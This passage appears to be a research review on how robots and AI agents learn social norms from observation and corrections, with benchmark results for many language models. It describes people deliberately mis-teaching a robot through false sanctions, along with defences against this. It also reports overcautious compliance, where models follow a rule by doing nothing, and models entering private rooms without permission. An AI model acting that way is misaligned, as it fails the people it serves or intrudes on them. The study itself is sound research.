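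### A country label is not a fact about a person

Even a perfect national average would be a weak guide to an individual, because people from the same country differ widely. In a 2019 paper, Bruno and colleagues warn that a robot with only national knowledge will end up with stereotypes, such as that all British women have tea at five. But in one of the paper's scripts, a robot sees a woman wearing a sari, infers that she is Indian and greets her with a *namaste*. Many women who wear saris would be happy with that, but some have lived in England all their lives and would find it odd.

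An agent may also not know which label applies. Mrs. Christou had spent 55 years in the UK when she met the robot in the script, so a British profile might have suited her as well as a Greek Cypriot one. The robot asks what she would like to be called, but it hugs her without asking. Unlike a wrong guess about her name, an unwanted hug can't be taken back. It would be safer for the robot to use the profile only to decide what to ask about first, and to get permission before touching anyone.

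Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that generated norms can turn a common practice into an obligation or make a country seem uniform. They recommend that users be able to explain their circumstances, dispute a norm and decline advice based on it. This is feasible in a care home, where residents can say which culture they identify with, as they did in the CARESSES trial. A delivery robot has no such conversation with the people it passes, so it has to rely on its location and, if it can, on how people there behave.

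## What can an agent learn by watching people and being corrected?

An agent can learn a simple convention, such as which side people pass on, by watching just a few people, provided they act independently and mostly follow the local norm. It learns much less from watching about what people disapprove of. Corrections help with this somewhat, but countries differ in whether people think it right to confront someone who breaks a norm, so a robot can be corrected for a mistake in one country but not in another. While it is unsure, it can ask someone, copy someone or act cautiously, but each option has a drawback.

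### Working out the passing side

An agent detects a norm by inference. It starts with a belief about which norm holds, checks how well each possible norm explains what people do, and adjusts its belief accordingly.

Suppose stored knowledge about the country makes a hospital robot 90 percent sure that people pass on the left. It then sees five people pass on the right and one on the left, and it assumes that people follow the norm 80 percent of the time. Someone who passes on the right is four times as likely to do so if the norm is "right" (80 percent) as if it is "left" (20 percent). Each such person therefore multiplies the odds of "right" by 4, and the one who passes on the left divides them by 4:

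odds of "right" = (0.1/0.9) × 4⁵ ÷ 4 = (0.1/0.9) × 4⁴ ≈ 28

Odds of 28 to 1 mean a probability of 97 percent, so six people are enough to overturn a fairly confident belief. The table shows how much this result depends on the robot's assumptions.

| Assumption about the six people | Odds of "right" | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, follow the norm 80% of the time | (1/9) × 4⁴ | 97% |
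| Independent, follow the norm 60% of the time | (1/9) × 1.5⁴ | 36% |
| One group, whose choice counts once | (1/9) × 4 | 31% |
| One group of tourists keeping to the side they use at home | (1/9) × 1 | 10% |

If a robot sees six people keep right while walking together, most of them probably did so because the person in front did, so the robot has effectively seen one choice. If they are tourists following their own country's convention, it has learned nothing about the local one. The robot also has to watch more people where they follow the convention less consistently. In the ACME dataset, pedestrians at the Singaporean and Japanese sites kept left less consistently than Germans and Americans kept right.

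A robot can reduce these errors by counting people who arrive together as one observation and by watching at different times of day. *Rational learners and parochial norms* proposes that people also reason statistically about whom a rule covers, instead of assuming that whatever a group does is a rule for it.

### What watching leaves out

Counting what people do reveals only the descriptive norm, and rare behavior is especially hard to interpret. In a month of watching a hospital lobby, a robot might never see anyone sing or walk backward. The footage wouldn't show that people would disapprove of the singing but find walking backward merely pointless. Detours can help a robot distinguish disapproved behavior from pointless behavior. If visitors keep walking the long way around an empty stretch of floor, something other than convenience is probably keeping them off it. *Learning and Sustaining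 Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) builds on this idea with simulated agents that suspect a norm when others act against their own interests.

The most strongly enforced norms may produce the least evidence, because people rarely break them and so others rarely have to object. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting prohibitions without enforcement among its research questions on learning a society's norms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *NormGym*, a test in which an AI agent has to discover a community's hidden norm. At least one character breaks the norm in every session, whereas a robot in a real library can't count on seeing a violation.

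### Reactions as evidence

If someone does sing in the lobby and three people turn and frown, the robot learns that singing is unwelcome as well as rare. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses that everyone who sees or hears about a sanction learns from it. A robot can therefore learn from a reprimand aimed at somebody else.

An agent that learns from people's reactions first has to recognize them. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, participants judged a norm violation most likely when a group looked angry, less likely when it looked sad, and least likely when it looked neutral. Greeks, however, treated sadness and anger as about equally strong signs, unlike Germans, Israelis and Americans. A robot that looked only for angry faces might miss some signs of a violation that Greek onlookers would notice.

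Much disapproval never reaches the offender. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, had 257 Dutch adults report the violations they encountered over two weeks. In their daily reports, participants had gossiped about the offender in 44 percent of cases, confronted them in 35 percent and avoided them in 35 percent. They were much more likely to confront someone who had wronged them personally, and they rarely confronted the offender when both offender and victim were strangers.

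The strength of a reaction is also a poor guide to how much a norm matters. The Dutch participants were slightly less likely to confront people over behavior they considered more wrong. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes a field experiment in which people did not punish severe violations more than mild ones, and worried more about retaliation when the violation was severe. Few people would expect a delivery robot to retaliate, but many may see no point in complaining to it.

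### Confrontation, gossip and avoidance in 57 countries

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people, most of them students, to rate ten scenarios. One was an animation of someone depleting a shared resource. Others described out-of-place behavior, such as singing in a library or sleeping in a restaurant, or a harsh response to someone else's behavior. For each, participants rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark to the person, gossip about them, avoid them in future, or do nothing. The figures for physical confrontation come from two scenarios in which someone responded that way.

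The table gives the average ratings, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate), and their correlations with two characteristics of countries.

| Response | Average rating | Correlation with median income | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Verbal confrontation | 2.61 | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | 0.58 | −0.16 |
| Avoiding the person | 2.02 | −0.37 | 0.37 |
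| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | −0.67 | 0.50 |

Almost everywhere, the worse people considered a behavior, the more appropriate they found it to confront, gossip about or avoid the person responsible. The highest-rated response was verbal confrontation in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, the highest-rated sanction was gossip, and in Thailand it was avoidance. Countries that approved more of gossip approved less of the other sanctions, especially physical confrontation (a correlation of −0.72). The researchers adjusted for people's habits in using the scale, which slightly exaggerates such negative correlations but is unlikely to explain one this strong.

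Tightness had almost no relationship with approval of verbal confrontation, which is surprising because one might expect people in tight cultures to speak up more. An engineer therefore can't use a tightness score to predict whether bystanders will complain directly to a robot.

If a robot parks across a doorway, people in one country may tell it to move within a minute, while people in another may squeeze past and complain to each other later, where the robot can't hear them. A company that compared complaints would conclude that the robot fits in better in the second country, and a robot that learned only from protests would keep blocking doorways there.

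The ratings concern hypothetical violations by people, and most participants lived in cities with universities. The ratings do have some relation to conduct, since people reported using a sanction more often in countries where participants rated it higher, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) also found national differences among 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China, with more social control of uncivil behavior in China than in the UK.

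### Bayesian norm identification

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, developed an algorithm that learns from both ordinary behavior and sanctions. It represents the world as a network of places, and each norm restricts how agents may move between them. It works as follows:

1. The agent lists every candidate norm of certain types, such as "never enter place A" or "after place B, go straight to place C."
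2. It watches someone travel from a start to a goal and notes any point at which others sanctioned them.
3. For each candidate, it calculates how likely the route would be if that norm held, and how likely it would be if there were no norms. It assumes that people who comply choose at random among the routes that don't break the norm.
4. It does the same for the sanctions, allowing for violations that nobody punishes and for punishments that have nothing to do with a norm.
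5. It multiplies the candidate's odds by both likelihood ratios, and repeats this for every new journey.
6. It obeys the candidates with the highest odds, even if some of them are probably not norms.

The researchers compared the Bayesian agent with older methods in simulations with 35 places, after it had seen 20 journeys. When others broke the norms 1 percent of the time, 65 percent of the routes the agent considered acceptable complied with the real norms, and it accepted 96 percent of the compliant routes. When others broke the norms 60 percent of the time, the figures were 62 and 81 percent. One older method needed frequent violations and another assumed almost none. Both inferred so many false norms that they accepted at most 5 percent of the compliant routes. The Bayesian agent did far better, but about a third of the routes it accepted still broke a norm. It also knew everyone's goals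 and possible routes, which a robot in a lobby would have to guess.

The national differences in sanctions matter at step 4. Cranefield and colleagues assumed that about 98 percent of violations draw a visible sanction. The table also shows what their formula gives at lower rates, keeping their 1 percent chance of an unrelated punishment.

| Violations that draw a sanction | One sanction multiplies the odds by | One violation without a sanction multiplies the odds by |
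|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 41 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.95 |

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a norm forbids waiting in a doorway. It waits there three times and nobody objects. The probability of a norm falls to 18 percent if people there object to 40 percent of violations, but only to 46 percent if they object to 5 percent, in which case the robot has learned almost nothing. A robot that assumed the 40 percent rate where the true rate was 5 percent would wrongly treat silence as permission.

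*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* is later work on the same problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores possible explanations by random sampling, which is useful when there are too many to check one by one.

### Learning from uncertain evidence

A probability of 50 percent can mean that the evidence is evenly split or that there isn't any. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) separates these cases by giving each norm an interval. The lower end is the support for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. An agent that knows nothing about drinking in libraries starts with the interval from 0 to 1, which narrows as evidence comes in.

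The evidence can come from people or signs, and each source can support a norm, count against it or give no information. The algorithm takes one source at a time, calculates what the interval would be given that source, and blends the result with the previous interval. One weight controls how much the old belief counts and another how much the new evidence counts, so a librarian can have more influence than a child running between the shelves. The weights can also help when norms change. With the simple odds calculation for passing sides, a robot that had seen 200 more people on the left than on the right would need to see 200 extra people on the right to cancel that out.

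To test the algorithm, Sarathy and colleagues used survey answers about which actions are permitted in a library and a boardroom. Two simulated agents received the answers as if they were observing people while walking from the library into the boardroom. The first always knew which room it was in, but the second was unsure near the door. In the survey, 42 percent of respondents said talking was permitted in the library. The first agent's interval ran from 0.27 to 0.64, which includes that figure. The second agent's interval, 0.57 to 0.78, was too high because the agent had counted some answers about the boardroom, where everyone said talking was permitted, as evidence about the library. The extra data also narrowed the interval, making the agent more certain of its wrong estimate. A robot that confuses a café with the reading room next to it could make the same mistake.

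Sarathy (2019) argues in a follow-up paper, *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*, that programming a fixed set of norms in advance is not enough, because norms can change as agents join and leave a society.

### Rule induction in a simulated community

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether an agent could learn several norms at once without seeing any sanctions. In their simulation, agents gather apples that grow more slowly when a nearby river is dirty. Three experienced agents follow five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's land and, for those with the role of cleaner, cleaning the river when it gets too dirty. A newcomer watches them for 300 time steps and considers 68 possible norms:

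1. For each possible norm, it works out what the others would do if they pursued their own interests but respected that norm.
2. It compares this prediction with what they actually do and updates the norm's probability.
3. It accepts the norm once the probability reaches 95 percent.

Watching for longer led the newcomer to accept more real norms but also more false ones. By the end, it had accepted 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real, down from 47 percent a quarter of the way through.

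The newcomer inferred some false norms from coincidences. The cleaner kept the river from getting more than 55 percent dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that and concluded that doing so was forbidden. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions." The newcomer also made the opposite error. It tended to conclude that the farmer had no duty to pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. A hospital robot could similarly see nurses rush past a hand-sanitizer dispenser in emergencies and infer that nobody has to use it.

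In another experiment, three agents started with no norms and learned from each other. They came to share norms, many of which served no purpose. Robots in the same building that learned from each other might likewise end up following rules that no person there had heard of.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) describe agents that see every sanction in the community, learn from them to classify behavior as approved or disapproved, and are motivated to punish what the group punishes. This can create and stabilize norms. But learning norms by this general kind of trial and error can take millions of steps, according to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, so a robot learning this way could make more mistakes than any hospital would accept.

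### What language models learn from corrections

Newer work uses general-purpose language models as the learners. In *NormGym*, a model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where scripted characters follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, *NormGym* tests whether the newcomer can complete errands in new situations without ever breaking the norm.

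Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55 percent of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 91 percent, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it.

The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other characters' violations, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one session, GPT-5.6 Sol's working rule was to stay at least a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this rule 173 times without getting a red X, but revised it only after getting one itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes. Training a small model on similar norms raised its success rate from 0 to 14 percent but did not make it noticeably better at learning from others.

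This is a serious weakness for a robot, because it would have to annoy people before it could learn what to avoid. The red X also makes the task easier than real life. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often sanction others with silence, avoidance or exclusion, and these don't reveal which rule someone has broken.

### Asking, copying and playing safe

Asking is often the quickest way to settle a doubt, but it interrupts someone. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate when it is worthwhile for a robot that has failed at a task, and the same reasoning applies to norms. In their example, acting correctly costs 1 unit, acting wrongly costs 11, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, unhelpful 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. If p is the probability that the robot's own guess is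 right, the expected costs are:

cost of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11

cost of asking = 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (cost of acting) + 0.05 × 11

A robot that is right 40 percent of the time should ask, since the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. At 80 percent it should act, because the penalty is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. The two penalties are equal when the robot is right 59 percent of the time.

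How sure a robot must be to act without asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the penalty for acting wrongly were 31 units, the robot should ask unless it was at least 82 percent sure, and if the penalty were only 4, asking would never be worthwhile. So a robot that is unsure which side to pass on should usually pick the more likely one, but it should ask before moving a patient's belongings. The six open models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not reason this way. They asked just as often when the penalty for asking changed fourfold, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. The researchers recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and explicit penalties. Measuring accuracy is harder for norms than for a dropped object, because someone first has to establish what the local norm is.

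A robot also shouldn't pester the same person with questions. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) treats an interruption as most disruptive right after its last question and less disruptive as time passes. It asks only when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption, and then chooses the question that would reduce its uncertainty most.

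A robot can copy a nearby person without interrupting anyone, and this works well for coordination conventions. But it may copy someone with a different role, such as a pharmacist who walks behind the counter, or pick up habits that have nothing to do with the norm. Wynn and colleagues tested language models by placing each in an online debate whose members ignored anyone who broke a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. Some members also had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The models copied the quirks along with the rule, even when a word limit meant that the quirks left less room for the rest of the message. Children also copy pointless actions, but less often when they have something to lose by it.

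Stronger models may be more selective about which habits they treat as norms. When Li and colleagues gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100 percent for six of the eight norms tested. But these were norms the model had already learned perfectly without the distraction.

A robot can play safe by obeying any norm that might hold, as Cranefield's agent did. This prevents some offenses, but it also makes the robot avoid things nobody minds, and it doesn't help the robot choose which side to pass people on. The robot may never find out that it was too cautious, because people seldom scold someone for being needlessly careful.

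*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, sensibly lets an unsure robot either ask first or make one low-risk attempt that it can undo. If someone corrects the robot, it must put things right. It must always ask before throwing something away, changing a device's settings or touching anything private. Asking and then doing nothing counts as a failure. Fewer mistakes are reversible in public, where a robot can back out of a doorway but can't take back a patient's name that it has read aloud.

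### Bad samples and deliberate mis-teaching

A robot that learns from corrections can learn the wrong thing if the people it meets are unrepresentative, for example because they are visitors or all work the same shift. If one irritable receptionist scolds it for using an elevator that everyone else is happy to share, it could stop using the elevator and stay on the ground floor.

Some people may mislead a robot on purpose. With the settings in Cranefield's experiments, a single sanction multiplies the odds that a norm exists by 98, so three teenagers who shout at a robot whenever it uses a ramp would multiply them by about 940,000. If the robot instead assumed a 20 percent chance that any action would draw an unrelated punishment, three shouts would multiply the odds by about 120. Counting the teenagers as one source would reduce this to about 5. But the robot would then respond more slowly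 to genuine complaints.

Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving more weight to trustworthy agents and less to those who often sanction them. For a robot, this could mean trusting hospital staff over passers-by. But staff may not notice what bothers patients, and a wheelchair user may be the only person who objects to a robot waiting on the ramp. An operator could let the robot act on a single complaint when the change is harmless, such as waiting somewhere else, and have a person review any change that would restrict access or service. The robot should not learn to block a fire exit, however many people shout at it.

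## How well do current models follow everyday norms when tested?

Models usually follow an everyday norm if someone states it, but often break it otherwise. In one simulator, three leading models completed most of their errands but followed the relevant norm only a quarter of the time. In a later test that gave models the house rules, the best ones succeeded in 87 percent of episodes. Models are also poor at judging from an image whether behavior is acceptable in a particular country. Companies have since replaced the top models from all but the latest test, so the newest models may do better than the older scores suggest.

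### Choosing the most appropriate action

In the least demanding tests, a model judges behavior without having to act. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of people interacting. For each video, the model picks the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe. The right answer is to get to dry ground first, instead of stepping straight in or walking away. AI models drafted the options, and two people checked each question.

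People got both the action and the justification right 92.4 percent of the time. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7 percent, followed by o4-mini (50.0) and GPT-4.1 (49.8). Always choosing the same option would score up to 25.3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 22.1 percent without the video. All these models now have successors.

Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 questions to see where it went wrong. More than 70 percent of the errors concerned norms, such as misjudging which actions were sensible or which of two norms should take priority, while fewer than a quarter came from misreading the video. The models did well on safety and coordination but poorly on making their intentions clear to others, which was also a weakness of the airport cleaning robots. Everyone who checked the questions was from the United States, so the scores measure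 agreement with American judgments.

*SocialNav-SUB* (2025) uses a similar format for robot navigation. Its scenes come from SCAND, a dataset of robot drives also used to train ViNT. Each model receives views of the scene from the robot's camera and from above, with every pedestrian numbered. It answers questions about where people are, how they move over time and how they are interacting. Several people answered the same questions to provide a human standard. Because the numbers and the overhead view show where everyone is, a wrong answer is more likely to come from misinterpreting the situation than from missing a person.

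### Working out which object someone means

Norms can also determine what an instruction means. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and there is one clean mug and two with leftover coffee. They probably want the clean one, unless they are washing up. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on SNIC, a set of 9,000 ambiguous requests like this. Each question describes a task and five to eight objects in text. The right choice depends on one of seven norms, such as serving with clean items, or on which of two conflicting norms takes priority.

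The researchers gave the models a plain description of each scene, then added a formal-language version that left no doubt about which object was which, and finally a list of all the norms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Description only | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
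| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

The formal version made little difference on average, so vague wording was not the main problem. Adding the norms raised the average for all 12 models from 44 to 71 percent. GPT-4.1 still had to work out which listed norm applied, and it almost always did. It could evidently apply these norms but often failed to without a reminder.

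The near-perfect score shows that GPT-4.1 followed the researchers' rules, but not necessarily that it understands people. The "right" object is the one that more survey participants chose than any other, and the researchers kept only 51 of their 120 original scenes because participants most often chose a different object in the rest. Even in the scenes they kept, the share of participants who chose only the "right" object ranged from 31 to 65 percent, depending on the norm. Some of the models' "wrong" answers may therefore be ones that many people would also give. The test also doesn't allow clarifying questions such as "The clean one?", which a real robot could ask.

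### Judging behavior in 16 countries

A preference for clean mugs is common almost everywhere, so SNIC reveals little about local knowledge. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests local knowledge with 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. Each pair shows two similar scenes that differ in a detail that matters in that country. In one pair, the scene is a gift in Japan of a plate decorated with koi. One plate has three fish, which have no special meaning, and the other has four, which would cause offense because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

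The model receives one image at a time, along with the country's name, and classifies the behavior as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly. A model that guessed at random would get one pair in nine right, or 11 percent. One that always gave the same answer would score zero, because the two images never have the same label.

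AI tools produced most of the images, and about 7 percent of the pairs are real photographs. The researchers recruited 212 people from the 16 countries to check the pairs and kept 3,272 of 8,456 candidates.

None of the 21 models did well. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, getting 25.3 percent of pairs right, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7 percent. The models had particular trouble with offensive behavior. On a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many offensive images a model catches with how often its warnings are right, Gemini 3 Flash scored 54 and GPT-5.2 scored 18. Real photographs were also harder than generated images. On a similar measure covering all three labels, Gemini 3 Flash scored 58 on generated images and 37 on photographs, which are closer to what a robot's camera records.

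The results only partly support Yerukola and colleagues' claim that models did worse on the Global South and non-Western countries. In Kenya and India, 17 of the 21 models scored below their own overall level, and in Indonesia 16 did. But 15 did in the United States, the same number as in China, Peru and Vietnam, and Egypt, Brazil and Argentina were among the easiest countries. The American result is based on only 92 pairs, so it could partly reflect which norms were in the test.

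### Seeing versus knowing

A model can fail on the koi plate because it miscounts the fish or because it doesn't know that four is considered unlucky in Japan. To separate these causes, Yerukola and colleagues gave the models written descriptions, such as one of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models classified correctly.

| Model | Image only | Image and description | Description only |
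|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| Average of the 12 leading models | 18.5 | 27.5 | 32.4 |

GPT-5.2 doubled its score when it read a description instead of looking at the image, so much of its difficulty was in finding the relevant fact in the image. Even with the description, it failed on more than half of the pairs. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that judging whether behavior fits a culture is the biggest barrier, although they caution that the comparison doesn't separate the causes cleanly. Some of the remaining errors could also come from pairs that local people would disagree about.

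The descriptions in NormViz probably showed the models which details mattered as well as what was in the images. They are the prompts that the researchers used to generate or find the images, so they mention the important detail and leave out most of the rest. In EgoNormia, by contrast, another AI model described each video without being told which detail decided the answer. GPT-4o scored 39.8 percent with the videos but only 21.0 percent with these descriptions, whereas in NormViz its score more than doubled when descriptions replaced the images. Part of the difference may be that videos are harder to describe than still images. Still, descriptions seem to help most when the writer already knows what matters, and a robot in a corridor would not have such descriptions.

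Training can fill some of the gaps. The researchers generated 64,000 more images, with explanations of what each showed and how it related to local norms, and trained a small model on them. Its score rose from 14.9 to 27.7 percent, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's. The gains were largest in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but the score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

### Following norms that nobody mentions

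A robot usually gets an errand and no question about norms at all. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, reproduced this situation in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. A trial works as follows:

1. The model receives a first-person image, a second image that numbers the objects, a list of available actions and an ordinary goal, such as collecting a toy bear from a pickup point. The image might show people lining up, but the instruction doesn't mention them.
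2. The model returns a sequence of actions, and the simulator carries it out and sends back a new image. This can happen up to three times.
3. The researchers' software scores separately whether the model reached the goal and whether it followed the norm. Cutting in line counts as a violation even if the robot ends up with the bear.

The researchers confirmed that every scene has a solution that reaches the goal and follows the norm. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. On average, the models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials, followed the norm in 24.7 percent and did both in 20.3 percent. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was reaching the goal by breaking the norm.

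Zhao and colleagues then repeated the trials with a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and again with the specific rule, such as using the crosswalk. The table shows the percentage of norm compliance for nine of the tasks and for all 11 combined.

| Task | No mention | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a host's belongings alone | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Giving way to someone | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
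| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Returning shared objects | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Giving priority to an elder | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Using the crosswalk | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Waiting in line | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| All 11 tasks | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |

Asking before entering a private room is the clearest case of a norm that models could follow but didn't apply on their own. When a friend asked for help finding a ball, the models almost always went into someone else's bedroom without permission, but they usually followed the rule when it was given to them.

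The two scores of zero are weaker evidence against the models. The models' goals were to mop a floor and to eat some bread, and a model that stopped once it had finished never put the mop back or washed the plate. Even without these two tasks, average compliance would be only 30 percent.

Even models that had just read "do not cut in line" went to the end of the line in only about a third of trials. They may have had trouble finding the right place to stand, as general-purpose models did in the earlier tests of robots joining lines.

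Stating a rule can also make a model too cautious. In the conversation task, the robot had to ask someone for directions without interrupting people who were already talking. It could follow the rule by speaking to nobody. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7 to 92.7 percent, but the share of trials in which the models both complied and asked for directions fell from 56.0 to 42.7 percent.

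These averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The 50 scenes for each task are variations on one template, so the 550 scenes test only 11 norms.

### What kind of help works?

To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of extra information. The table shows the results in percent.

| Extra information | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
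|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Hint from a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Description of the relevant scene facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The specific rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The retrieved norms barely helped, but describing the relevant facts helped almost as much as stating the rule. For the pickup point, the description was that several people were already standing in a line nearby. Gemini 3 Pro must already have encoded the norm against cutting in line, because the description didn't include it. Without the description, the model had failed to apply that norm to the people in the image.

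The figure for descriptions is probably somewhat too high, because some of them went beyond facts. The description for private rooms included an instruction to consider whether the model should enter even though the door was open, which comes close to stating the norm. The figure for retrieved norms may be too low, since the researchers didn't check whether the five norms were relevant to the scene.

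In EgoNormia, retrieving five examples from similar situations raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8 to 49.2 percent, while examples chosen at random raised it only to 41.3 percent. An example of what to do in a similar scene may be easier to apply than a general rule.

The small trained model is the most practical of the aids because nobody has to write anything for each scene. It uses the image and the goal to write a short hint about what matters and which norm might apply. It named the right norm in 67.3 percent of scenes. When the researchers hid the image from the small model, Gemini 3 Pro's joint success rate fell from 46.0 to 15.8 percent, so the hints depended on what was in the scene. The hints were much more useful for some tasks than others, with joint success ranging from 16 percent for private rooms to 94 percent for giving way.

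### Following the rules of the house

*LUDIUS*, published in November 2026, tests newer models and tells them the rules. A model controls a household robot that can talk, gesture, fetch things and hand them over, while simulated residents react to what it does. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes in six editions, each covering a week in one home. One edition, with 100 episodes, follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. Its rules include serving elders before children. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot succeeded.

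| Model | Seollal edition | All six editions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87 | 82.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 87 | 77.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 72 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 24.3 |

Models have improved quickly since GPT-4o, though not all of the improvement is in understanding norms. GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing. A separate score measures whether the robot attempted an appropriate response, even if it failed to carry it out. On the Seollal edition, GPT-4o scored 56 percent on this measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 91 percent.

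Models could have passed because they already knew Korean customs. To check, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to, for example, serve children before elders or hand an item to an elder with one hand instead of two. Seven models had passed 57 times in total under the original rules, and they passed again in 56 of those cases under the reversed ones. In the only exception, Gemini 4 Argon ran out of calls because it kept searching its memory.

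An operator can therefore adapt a robot to a household by writing down the household's rules, even unusual ones. The result doesn't show that the models always obey, because it leaves out episodes they failed under the original rules. It also doesn't suggest that they would object to an unfair rule.

The scores are far higher than those in NormAct, where models that had read the rule achieved the goal and followed the rule in 50.6 percent of trials. Newer models may be one reason, but the tasks and the software around the model also differ. On the three general household editions of *LUDIUS*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46.2 percent of episodes with a minimal interface and 79.5 percent with better tools, a searchable memory and clearer instructions.

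### Noticing, knowing and obeying

These results fit together if following a norm takes several abilities. A robot serving soup at a family meal, for example, has to notice that the order of serving matters, know which order this family uses, and serve in that order without leaving anyone out. *LUDIUS* gives the robot the order, so it mainly tests whether the robot obeys. The norms in NormAct, such as not cutting in line, are familiar, so the main difficulty is noticing that they apply. The questions in NormViz are directly about whether behavior is acceptable, so a model doesn't have to realize that a norm is at stake, but it does have to spot the important detail and know the local custom.

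A weakness in any of these abilities limits how often a robot behaves correctly. As an invented example, suppose a robot detects that a norm is relevant in 60 percent of cases, identifies the local norm in 50 percent and follows it in 90 percent. If these chances are independent, the robot behaves correctly in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27 percent of cases. Following the norm every time would raise this to only 30 percent, while detecting its relevance in 90 percent of cases would raise it to about 41 percent.

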